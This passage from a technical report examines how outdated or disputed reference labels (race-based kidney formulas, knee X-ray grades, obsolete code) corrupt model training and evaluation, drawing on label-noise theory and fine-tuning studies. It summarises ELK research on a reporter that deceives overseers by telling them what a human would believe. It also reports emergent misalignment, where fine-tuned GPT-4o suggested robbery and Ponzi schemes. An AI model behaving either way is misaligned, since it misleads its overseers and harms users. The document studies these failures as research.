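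In September 2021, a joint task force recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that does not include race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned formulas that include race from 27 July 2022. In *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, OPTN acknowledges that the old practice systematically underestimated how sick some Black patients were.

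In 2023 the network also required hospitals to find the affected patients and backdate their waiting time. Researchers at the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction over the following year. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, but did not change significantly among other candidates.

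Correcting an old value requires the measurements behind it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible patients (38%) at one transplant centre lacked the necessary laboratory records. Developers would have the same problem if a training set recorded only "moderate kidney disease" and not the creatinine level. An old formula can also stay in research data long after clinics stop using it. According to *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates*, the Global Burden of Disease 2021 study, a worldwide estimate of illness, used the 2009 version of CKD-EPI as its reference equation and adjusted data from other equations to match.

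### Knee X-rays graded on the wrong scale

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 for a healthy joint to 4 for severe damage. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s in white British populations. No newer scale has replaced it, but its grades predict pain poorly. Many patients with low grades are in pain, and some with high grades feel little or none.

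In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than others, even at the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Another is that the damage is in the knee and the scale misses it. A team of computer scientists, economists and a physician tested this by changing the reference. They trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than the radiologist's grade. (The network also practised predicting the grade and 18 other features of the image, to help it learn what matters in a knee.)

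The data covered 4,172 patients, and the team tested the network on 1,295 of them whose X-rays it had not trained on. Patients had rated their pain on a 100-point scale. On average, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The team then compared patients whose knees were equally damaged, first according to the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and then according to the network:

| Measure of damage held equal | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
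|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the gap in pain as the grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). Much of the extra pain therefore corresponded to something visible in the knee.

To check whether the network had instead learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients, the team tested its scores among patients of the same race. The scores still predicted pain better than the grades did. A network trained on data with no Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large, diverse sets.

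Reported pain is also an imperfect reference. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. In a simulation, using the network's scores instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. But nobody followed the patients through surgery, and the team didn't show that treating patients according to the scores would help them.

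A model trained on the grades would have looked very good, since the same kind of network accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade when the team trained it to predict that. *Automatic assessment of knee osteoarthritis severity in portable devices* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) points out that surgeons vary in how they apply the scale, but getting them all to agree would only make the same grade more consistent.

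Developers have a practical reason to keep using the K-L scale. According to National Academies slides on the study, every hospital stores X-rays with the radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of pain are much harder to find. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) were still building models around the scale in *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade*.

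### Old answers in software

A reference program can go out of date when the software it depends on changes. Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, deprecated its `append` method for tables in version 1.4 and removed it in version 2.0, released in April 2023. A reference solution from 2021 that calls this method crashes on current versions of pandas. But developers often test code with the original library versions so that results are repeatable. The old solution still passes those tests, and a model can go on learning from it.

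Code that follows obsolete security advice can run without errors. PBKDF2, a common method for protecting stored passwords, scrambles each password many times to slow down anyone trying to guess it. Its specification from 2000 recommended at least 1,000 rounds. By 2023, the security non-profit OWASP recommended 600,000 for one common variant. A reference program with 1,000 rounds accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so it passes any ordinary functional test. But an attacker who steals the stored passwords can guess about 600 times as fast as with the newer setting.

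### Superseded or merely disputed

A standard is superseded when the body responsible for it has replaced or withdrawn it, and disputed when it remains in force but qualified people argue that it is wrong. The race term in kidney formulas is superseded in some places and disputed in others. US transplant programmes are no longer allowed to use it, but the European federation of clinical laboratories opposes the American change, according to *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations*.

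The new formula has critics in the United States too. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old formulas led to the same treatment advice for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. Williams also cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. If many of those people do have the disease, a developer who recalculates old reference labels with the new formula will introduce new errors while correcting others.

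Developers can reply that it isn't their job to settle such arguments. People who use a medical model often have to follow the official standard whatever they think of it, so the references should follow it too. This is plainly right for transplant listing. SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, explains that programmes may choose any formula without a race variable, so even a doctor who agrees with Williams can't list a patient under the old formula. A model that recommended it would give that doctor advice they couldn't use.

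This reply justifies a reference only if it follows the standard now in force, and only for questions about what the rules require. The formula can settle whether a patient officially qualifies for waiting time, but a direct measurement can contradict its estimate of how well the patient's kidneys work. Similarly, a Kellgren-Lawrence grade is a correct reference for what a radiologist would write but a poor one for how much damage is causing pain.

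A developer can find superseded references by comparing dates and versions, if the dataset includes them. That won't work for a disputed standard, because the latest edition still contains the disputed answer. Testing a disputed standard requires a different kind of measurement, such as the patients' pain reports that the knee researchers used.

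## Why the training signal cannot reveal a wrong reference

In the earlier drug example, the reference answer, drug A, comes from a withdrawn guideline, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.1. The usual loss in likelihood training is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability, here $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. This is fairly high and might lead a developer to suspect the reference. But the loss would be the same if the guideline were still in force, A were the right answer, and the model's preference for B were a mistake that training should correct. The prompt, the reference and the model are identical in both cases, so the loss is too.

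### Two worlds, one dataset

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. Training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $\tilde{y}_i$ is its reference, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $\ell$ measures how much the output differs from the reference. The true answer, $y_i$, does not appear in the formula.

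Imagine two worlds with the same inputs and references but different facts, so that every reference is right in the first world and the references on one topic are wrong in the second. Any given model has the same loss in both worlds. It also has the same gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters, so the same training run produces the same model. The loss curve and the items with the highest loss are the same too. Any test for wrong references that uses only those numbers must therefore give the same result in both worlds, and that result is wrong in one of them.

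Contrastive training and reinforcement learning have the same limitation. A contrastive loss depends on the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and a verifier's reward depends on the model's answer and the answer key. Neither includes a separate check on whether the preference label or the answer key is correct.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) give a numerical example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. Suppose 70% of the labels on some kind of input are positive. The true label might always be positive, with annotators wrong 30% of the time. Or it might be positive 70% of the time, with annotators mislabeling 10% of the positives and 23.3% of the negatives, since $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.233 \times 0.3 = 0.7$. "Positive" is the best guess in both cases, so a developer loses little by not knowing which is true. But the labels would look the same if the true label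 were always negative and annotators were wrong 70% of the time, and then the best guess would be "negative".

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two worlds in which a developer should make opposite choices between a trained model and the imperfect source of its labels. The inputs, labels and model are the same in both worlds. In one, the model's mean squared error is 4.25 and the source's is 3.25, so training increased the error. In the other, the model's error is 8.25 and the source's is 11.25, so training reduced it. Without some true answers, no rule for choosing between the model and the source can beat a coin toss in both worlds.

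How much accuracy does this cost? Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, answer this for classification with $K$ classes. Call an input misleading if its most likely label differs from its most likely true class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs that are misleading. For any method that trains only on the given labels, there is some case in which its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least

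$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon$$

More data of the same kind does not lower this floor. With two classes and 10% misleading inputs, the floor is 5 percentage points. Reaching it would require identifying the suspect inputs and guessing at random on those. Developers don't know which inputs are suspect, so they train on all the labels as given, which can add the full 10 points of error. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this approach adds no more than $\varepsilon$ to the error, so in the worst case a cleverer method can do only slightly better. The result assumes that no other information about the errors is available.

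### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose there are two classes and random errors reverse a share $r$ of the references, regardless of the input. A model with true accuracy $a$ matches a reference when both are right or both are wrong. Its expected score is therefore

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = (1-2r)a + r$$

While the reference error rate $r$ is below one half, the score rises with true accuracy $a$, so better models still rank higher. If 10% of the references are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 95% score 82% and 86%, which narrows the gap from five points to four. If 40% are wrong, the ranking is still right on average, but the gap is only one point and a developer needs about 25 times as many test items to detect it. At 50%, every model scores 50% and the references contain no information.

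This formula is the two-class case of a result in Toner and Storkey (2024), *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the ranking stays correct until 90% of the labels are wrong. They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits after corrupting 36% of the labels in this way. At each stage of training they scored it against both the corrupted and the original labels, and the pairs of scores fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

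Random errors are also less harmful as training data, because the right answer is still the most common label for each kind of input. In the worst version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by people, about 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of the images are misleading in the sense defined above. They used the faulty labels to train a simple classifier on image features from a model that had learned without labels, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

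### When held-out items share the errors

Developers usually judge a model on held-out items, which it has not trained on. This exposes a model that has memorised random errors, because the same errors don't recur in the held-out set. But if the held-out references come from the same source as the training references, they contain the same systematic errors, so the test doesn't expose a model that has learned them.

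Take 1,000 held-out questions with two possible answers, of which 100 have wrong references. In the systematic case, these are the 100 questions on one topic, and their references all follow an outdated guideline. In the random case, the 100 errors fall anywhere. The table compares three models:

| Model | True accuracy | Expected score, random errors | Score, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
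| Always right | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the old guideline on that topic | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Follows the old guideline and makes 50 other mistakes | 85% | 78% | 95% |

The scores rank the models correctly when the errors are random, but when the errors are systematic, a developer who picks the highest-scoring model gets one that gives outdated advice. The perfect model ranks last, behind one that is wrong on 150 questions. Each systematic error that a model learns raises its score by 0.1 percentage points and lowers its true accuracy by the same amount. The developer will also prefer training settings that help the model learn the errors, because those settings raise its score.

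Some experimental evidence seems to conflict with this. Toner and Storkey tested early stopping, which means halting training once accuracy on held-out items stops improving. Using ten datasets and six loss functions, they compared held-out sets that had correct labels with held-out sets whose labels were as faulty as the training labels. In 93% of the settings, the faulty set worked about as well as the correct one. These settings included some with errors spread unevenly across the classes.

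However, Toner and Storkey added the errors artificially, and in the main comparison they kept the true class as the most common label for every kind of input. When they raised the error rate until the true class was no longer always the most common label, the two methods' results immediately diverged. With an outdated guideline, the error rate is that high from the start, because the wrong answer is the usual reference answer on the affected questions.

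Even below that point, errors in a held-out set can lead to the wrong choice of model. Toner and Storkey prove that choosing models by their score on noisy labels is safe for every dataset and every set of candidate models only if the errors are uniformly random and the true class remains the most common label. In one test, 42% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class. When the size of a decision tree was chosen by its score on these labels, the tree's true accuracy was 18% below that of the best tree.

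### What extra information breaks the tie

To distinguish the two worlds, a developer needs some information that differs between them. One source is repeated labels. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to infer annotators' reliability from how often they agree, provided that they make their mistakes independently. In the simplest version, there are two classes and annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever class is true. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, $A_{ij}$, satisfies

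$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns. Three annotators give three equations, which have the solution

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels for each item. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with annotator 3 on 74%. If $p_1$ is the probability that annotator 1 is right, then $(2p_1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so annotator 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates do not show which is correct, because three annotators who are usually wrong can agree as often as three who are usually right. The developer has to assume that the annotators are right more often than not.

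In their work on identifiability, Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of classes, working out the error rates takes at least three independent labels per item. Three are enough, up to a renaming of the classes, if each label carries enough information to tell the classes apart.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. If three annotators follow the partly outdated guideline from the earlier example, the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 95% when the true figure is 77%, because it measures how well they apply the guideline. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related result for items that carry several labels at once. Three noisy labels are not enough to find the error rates of one label if the other two are still correlated when that label's true value is held fixed.

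When each item has only one label, a developer can treat the labels of its two nearest neighbours as extra labels for it, assuming that similar items have the same true answer. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which this assumption held for more than 99% of items when the measure of similarity came from a model trained on correct labels, and for around 80% when it came from one trained on faulty labels. But similar items are also the most likely to share a systematic error. For example, three similar questions about the same drug may all have the same outdated answer.

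Another approach estimates the flip rate from anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. If the developer knows that the true answer for a kind of input is always positive, but only 70% of the labels are positive, the flip rate for positives must be 30%. The developer then assumes that this rate applies to every other input of the same class. That is reasonable for clerical errors, but it fails for radiologists who recognise every obvious fracture and regularly miss faint ones, because the estimate from the obvious fractures would be zero.

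An outside check requires fewer assumptions, and even a small one can expose a common error. In the example with 1,000 questions, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 100 wrong references. The person checking the sample must use evidence other than the old guideline, or every reference in it will look correct. For linear models that learn from several imperfect sources, Li and Cai similarly conclude that the number of true labels needed to choose among the sources depends on how many independent differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the model's internal representation.

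Dates can also settle which of two conflicting answers is correct, since a publisher's records show whether a guideline is still in force. The training loss, however, is the same whether or not the publisher has withdrawn the guideline.

### Reporting what a person would say

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose the same problem for models that have information their trainers lack. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a planned series of actions. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

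The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reference answers come from people who have watched the video. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

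If the training examples are simple enough for people to judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When someone hides the theft too well for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the training data include even one such case with the human answer as its reference, the simulator has the lower loss, like the model that follows the old guideline in the table above.

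Better references help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who plans the tampering write the references. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software and the planner exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others finds nothing, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives an answer that contradicts the planner's reference. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred fits the new references perfectly, and it still fails when the system exploits a flaw that no person understands.

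In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues note that learning the direct translator in some sense "requires zero systematic error". They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, using an AI critic to point out possible mistakes in the human answers, and using training methods that need less data. They argue that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. For comparison, the lowest error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in their ten test sets was 15 in 10,000, although some of those errors were probably random.

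The vault thought experiment shows that a low loss does not rule out the human simulator, but it does not show how often real training would produce one. When the references are perfect, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn, and Christiano and colleagues regard this as a deeper problem than data errors. Developers could add a term to the loss that favours the translator, but such terms are hard to design. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would find plausible.

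### Does a large model know better?

A few wrong references may not stop a large language model from giving the right answer, because the text it learned from before fine-tuning may contain that answer. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's answers, give this idea some support. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. A model can therefore end up more accurate than its references.

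Knowing that the reference is wrong does not lower a model's loss. In the drug example, a model that gives the outdated answer a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, while a better-informed model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training reduces the loss by raising that probability, so it corrects what the model had learned about the newer drug as if it were an error.

The strong model's advantage can also fade as training goes on. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small image network that learned from a simpler one. When data were plentiful, the stronger network corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. Stopping early would help, but the developer would need to know when to stop. A held-out set with the same systematic errors is a poor guide, because the model's score on it can keep rising as the model learns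 those errors.

The type of error in the references also matters. Li and Cai show that a linear model filters out errors it cannot represent and inherits those it can. In one of their examples, the label sources have an average squared error of 5 in each of two scenarios, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A large language model can easily represent a rule such as "recommend drug A for this condition", so it is unlikely to filter out that sort of error. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises other theoretical work which similarly finds that models inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

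Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied whether a model can use its earlier knowledge to rewrite the references before training on them. They used a mathematical setting where the model has to infer which of several hidden concepts applies to a task. Training on either the labels from a weaker model or the rewritten ones left an error that more data cannot remove. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' answers did not improve its reasoning.

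Somerstep and colleagues also prove that an idealised procedure can recover the right answers in their setting by combining the model's knowledge from pretraining with the weak labels, though neither is enough alone. The procedure relies on strong assumptions about how the data arose and may be impractical for real tasks, but the result shows that pretraining knowledge can be useful evidence about the references.

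What a model learned in pretraining isn't always independent evidence about a reference, since the model may have read the same withdrawn guideline that the reference is based on. When the model and a reference disagree, a developer has a reason to check the reference. The time to look for such disagreements is before fine-tuning, because successful training on the reference removes them.

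## What likelihood training does with wrong references

When a model trains on the outdated answer from the earlier example, drug A, the probability of A rises. Most of the increase comes from a drop in the probability of drug B, the correct answer, even though B appears nowhere in the training example.

### How one wrong reference moves the scores

A model gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

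$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a reference $r$, the loss from the drug example, called cross-entropy, becomes:

$$\ell = -\ln p_r = -z_r + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its gradient with respect to each score is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = r]$$

The last term is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other answer. Training moves the scores in the direction opposite to the gradient. With starting probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, the update pushes A's score up by 0.9, B's down by 0.6 and C's down by 0.3, all multiplied by a step size. A step size of 1, far larger than a developer would use, shows the effect quickly:

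| | A (outdated, the reference) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After one step | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| After two steps | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| After three steps | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

B's probability falls the most because the probabilities must add up to one and B started with more than C. The model also loses some of the information it had learned about the other two drugs. B was initially twice as likely as C under the model, but after three steps the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

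The upward push on the reference is $1 - p_r$, so it is strongest where the reference surprises the model. A correct reference that already has a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, a ninth of the push on drug A. A developer can't simply weaken the large pushes, because a model also needs them to learn correct answers that it doesn't yet know. (Some loss functions for noisy labels do weaken them, at a price.)

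The loss for a longer reply is the sum of one such term per token. If the reference reads "The first-choice treatment is drug A", the model can already predict most of the words, so training mainly raises the probability of the drug's name. The tokens after the name then train the model to continue as if A were right, for example by giving A's dose.

### Learning the pattern, then the exceptions

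Similar items share most of the parameters that produce their scores, so their pushes combine. Suppose a group of questions is so alike that the model gives them all the same probabilities, and let $q_k$ be the share of their references that name answer $k$. The average gradient over the group is

$$p_k - q_k$$

and it reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the shares. If B is the right answer to 100 such questions and 20 references are wrong at random, half naming A and half naming C, the model settles at 0.8 for B and 0.1 for each of the others. Its top answer is still correct, though it is less confident than it should be. If all 100 references follow the withdrawn guideline, there is nothing to average out, and the model moves towards a probability of 1 for A.

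Averaging works only while the model treats the items alike, but a large network can learn to tell individual items apart and fit each one's label separately. In *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels*, Lu and He (2024) trained an image classifier on small photographs after corrupting 60% of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked early, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

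The network learns the correct references first because, early in training, they push the gradient in a consistent direction, while the random errors largely cancel. Once the network predicts the correct references well, $p_r$ is close to 1 for those items and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The wrong references still have a low $p_r$, so they come to dominate it. Lu and He found that in the early phase, before the network had learned the wrong labels, about 83% of the mislabelled images sat among images of their true class in its internal representation.

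Fine-tuning a language model usually involves only a few passes over the data, which leaves less time for memorisation. Limiting the passes does not protect against systematic errors, which the model can learn early, like any other recurring pattern.

### Fine-tuning language models on wrong labels

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of error. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a language model of about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Another language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced some labels with a random wrong option. In another run, they replaced them with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. They then tested each model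 on 1,065 new examples with unaltered labels and estimated how many clean training examples would have given the same accuracy.

| Labels changed | Accuracy | Equivalent number of clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | not estimated |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | about 1,100 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | not estimated |
| 20%, to the most confusable option | 79.4% | about 450 |

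At the same error rate, errors that always led to the same wrong option did more than twice as much harm as scattered ones. These confusable errors are only partly systematic by this report's definition, because chance decided which examples received them and the right label remained the most common. An outdated guideline that covers a whole topic should do more harm. However, the choice of confusable options drew on the test examples, which may have exaggerated the difference. Each noisy result also comes from a single run.

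Wrong labels also do more harm than missing ones. Deleting the 548 corrupted examples would have left about 2,270 clean ones, but training on the full set with 20% random errors worked only about as well as training on 1,100 clean examples. A clean half of the data, 1,413 examples, gave 84.8% on average, slightly better than the full noisy set. A clean fifth, 564 examples, did about as well as the full set with confusable errors. But more data helps average out random errors. Corrupting 20% of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points with half the examples and by 3.4 points with all of them.

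The effect of random errors also depends on how many different wrong answers are possible. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests on three models and three tasks. When 40% of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews were flipped, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% for the small Qwen2-0.5B and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2-7B. In English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the references with unrelated sentences lowered each of these models' scores by only about two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. A flipped review label is always the one other class, but the unrelated sentences differ from one another, so the model has no consistent wrong answer to learn.

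The exact figures are less reliable than that contrast. Llama-2's accuracy on reviews was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none. Its question-answering score dropped from 86 to 52 at 30% noise, then rose to 74 at 40%.

When wrong labels outnumber right ones, training can turn a model's knowledge upside down. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated three annotators for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics with two answer options. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. They fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5, an open language model:

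| Model size | Trained on correct labels | Trained on the noisy labels | Trained with REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 52.9% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| 250 million | 67.7% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| 780 million | 77.8% | 26.3% | 76.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The largest model learned the labels most closely, so in this case it answered the fewest questions correctly.

The method in the last column, REALM, also learns how far to trust each annotator. It treats a label from annotator $i$ as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

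$$\Pr(\text{annotator } i \text{ answers } k) = w_i\, p_k + (1 - w_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $k$, and $w_i$ is the annotator's expertise, which training adjusts along with the model. When $w_i$ is near zero, the annotator's labels barely affect the model. Training requires a record of who gave each label, but nobody has to supply correct answers.

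That record cannot fully explain the PIQA result, because a model that reversed every answer would match two annotators instead of one and reach a lower loss under this formula. Flan-T5 had most likely learned enough physics before this training to agree with the reliable annotator, and the training reinforced that agreement.

REALM also helped with labels from real crowd workers. It raised the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments, each marked by one worker as a personal attack or not. Half of these workers were deliberately chosen from the least reliable in the original pool. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset from trained raters of similar quality.

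REALM needs annotators who differ in quality. In one simulation, Ghiasvand and colleagues gave each annotator a different fixed pattern of mistakes. On the three datasets with at least four answer options, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well with these patterned errors as with random ones, probably because different annotators made different mistakes. If all the annotators followed the same outdated guideline, REALM would have no basis for rating one as less reliable than another.

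When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained for five times as many steps on science questions with noisy labels, the ordinary method's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1%, as the account of memorisation predicts. REALM's accuracy held steady or improved.

### When a model outgrows its labels

In the weak-to-strong experiments mentioned earlier (Burns et al., 2023), a weaker teacher model took the place of the unreliable annotator, and a stronger student model trained on the teacher's labels outperformed the teacher. Researchers have since worked out several conditions under which this can happen, mostly in simplified mathematical models.

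*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists three obstacles from earlier work that keep a student from copying its teacher exactly: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily than the teacher's, or training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. The paper also studies students with the same capacity as the teacher, which cannot fully reproduce the teacher when they see only a limited number of labelled examples.

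In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tie a student model's expected advantage over its teacher, the model that labeled its training data, to how much their predictions differ. A student that matched every label would have the teacher's error rate and no advantage. A close fit to the references, the usual measure of success in likelihood training, is therefore a bad sign when the references are flawed. Disagreement alone doesn't make the student better, since it can also differ from its teacher by making new mistakes.

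The gains can be large in theory. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in a simplified two-layer network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01. The paper also identifies conditions with smaller gains or none.

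Whether a student can avoid learning its teacher's errors depends on their source. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes the teacher's variable errors, which come from limited data and which a student can filter out, from gaps in what the teacher can represent. These gaps limit how good the student can become, because to match the teacher it discards information it could have learned. A guideline that leaves out the newer drug is a gap of this kind.

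A student may do better if its weaknesses differ from its teacher's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines teachers that rely on misleading cues, such as a background that often appears with one kind of animal. The student gains more when the two models are less alike. This suggests that a language model has the best chance of surpassing human references on subjects it learned about from other sources.

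### Damage to other facts

Training on a reference can also damage answers to questions outside the training set, even when the reference is true. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models make more factual errors after fine-tuning on facts they did not know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test by training a model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not, all with correct references. It tracks the model's accuracy on a separate set of facts that the model knew before training.

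Accuracy on these known facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It fell to 78% as the model began to learn the unfamiliar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

The cause seems to be interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places, for example that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, and it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

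Kaplan and colleagues didn't test wrong references in the main experiment, but there is reason to expect similar side effects. The model initially assigns a low probability to both unfamiliar facts and wrong references, so both produce large gradients. If drug A's name resembles those of other drugs, training on the outdated answer could disturb what the model knows about those drugs.

Two remedies reduce the loss of known facts, but probably neither separates correct new facts from wrong ones. A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. It would presumably learn wrong facts just as well. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. This should prevent it from learning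 an outdated drug recommendation, but also any correct recommendation it didn't already know.

References that go beyond a model's knowledge also affect how readily it guesses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied the share of factual claims in the training replies that the model, Qwen 3 4B, could already recall. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals the same, then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

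| Claims the model already knew | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model trained only on familiar claims was more accurate partly because it declined to write about unfamiliar people, and it gave fewer correct facts in total. Most of the harm had already appeared when half the claims were unfamiliar. Replacing outdated references with newer, correct ones may therefore still teach the model to guess if the new facts are unfamiliar to it.

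### From bad advice to broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than training on absurd ones.

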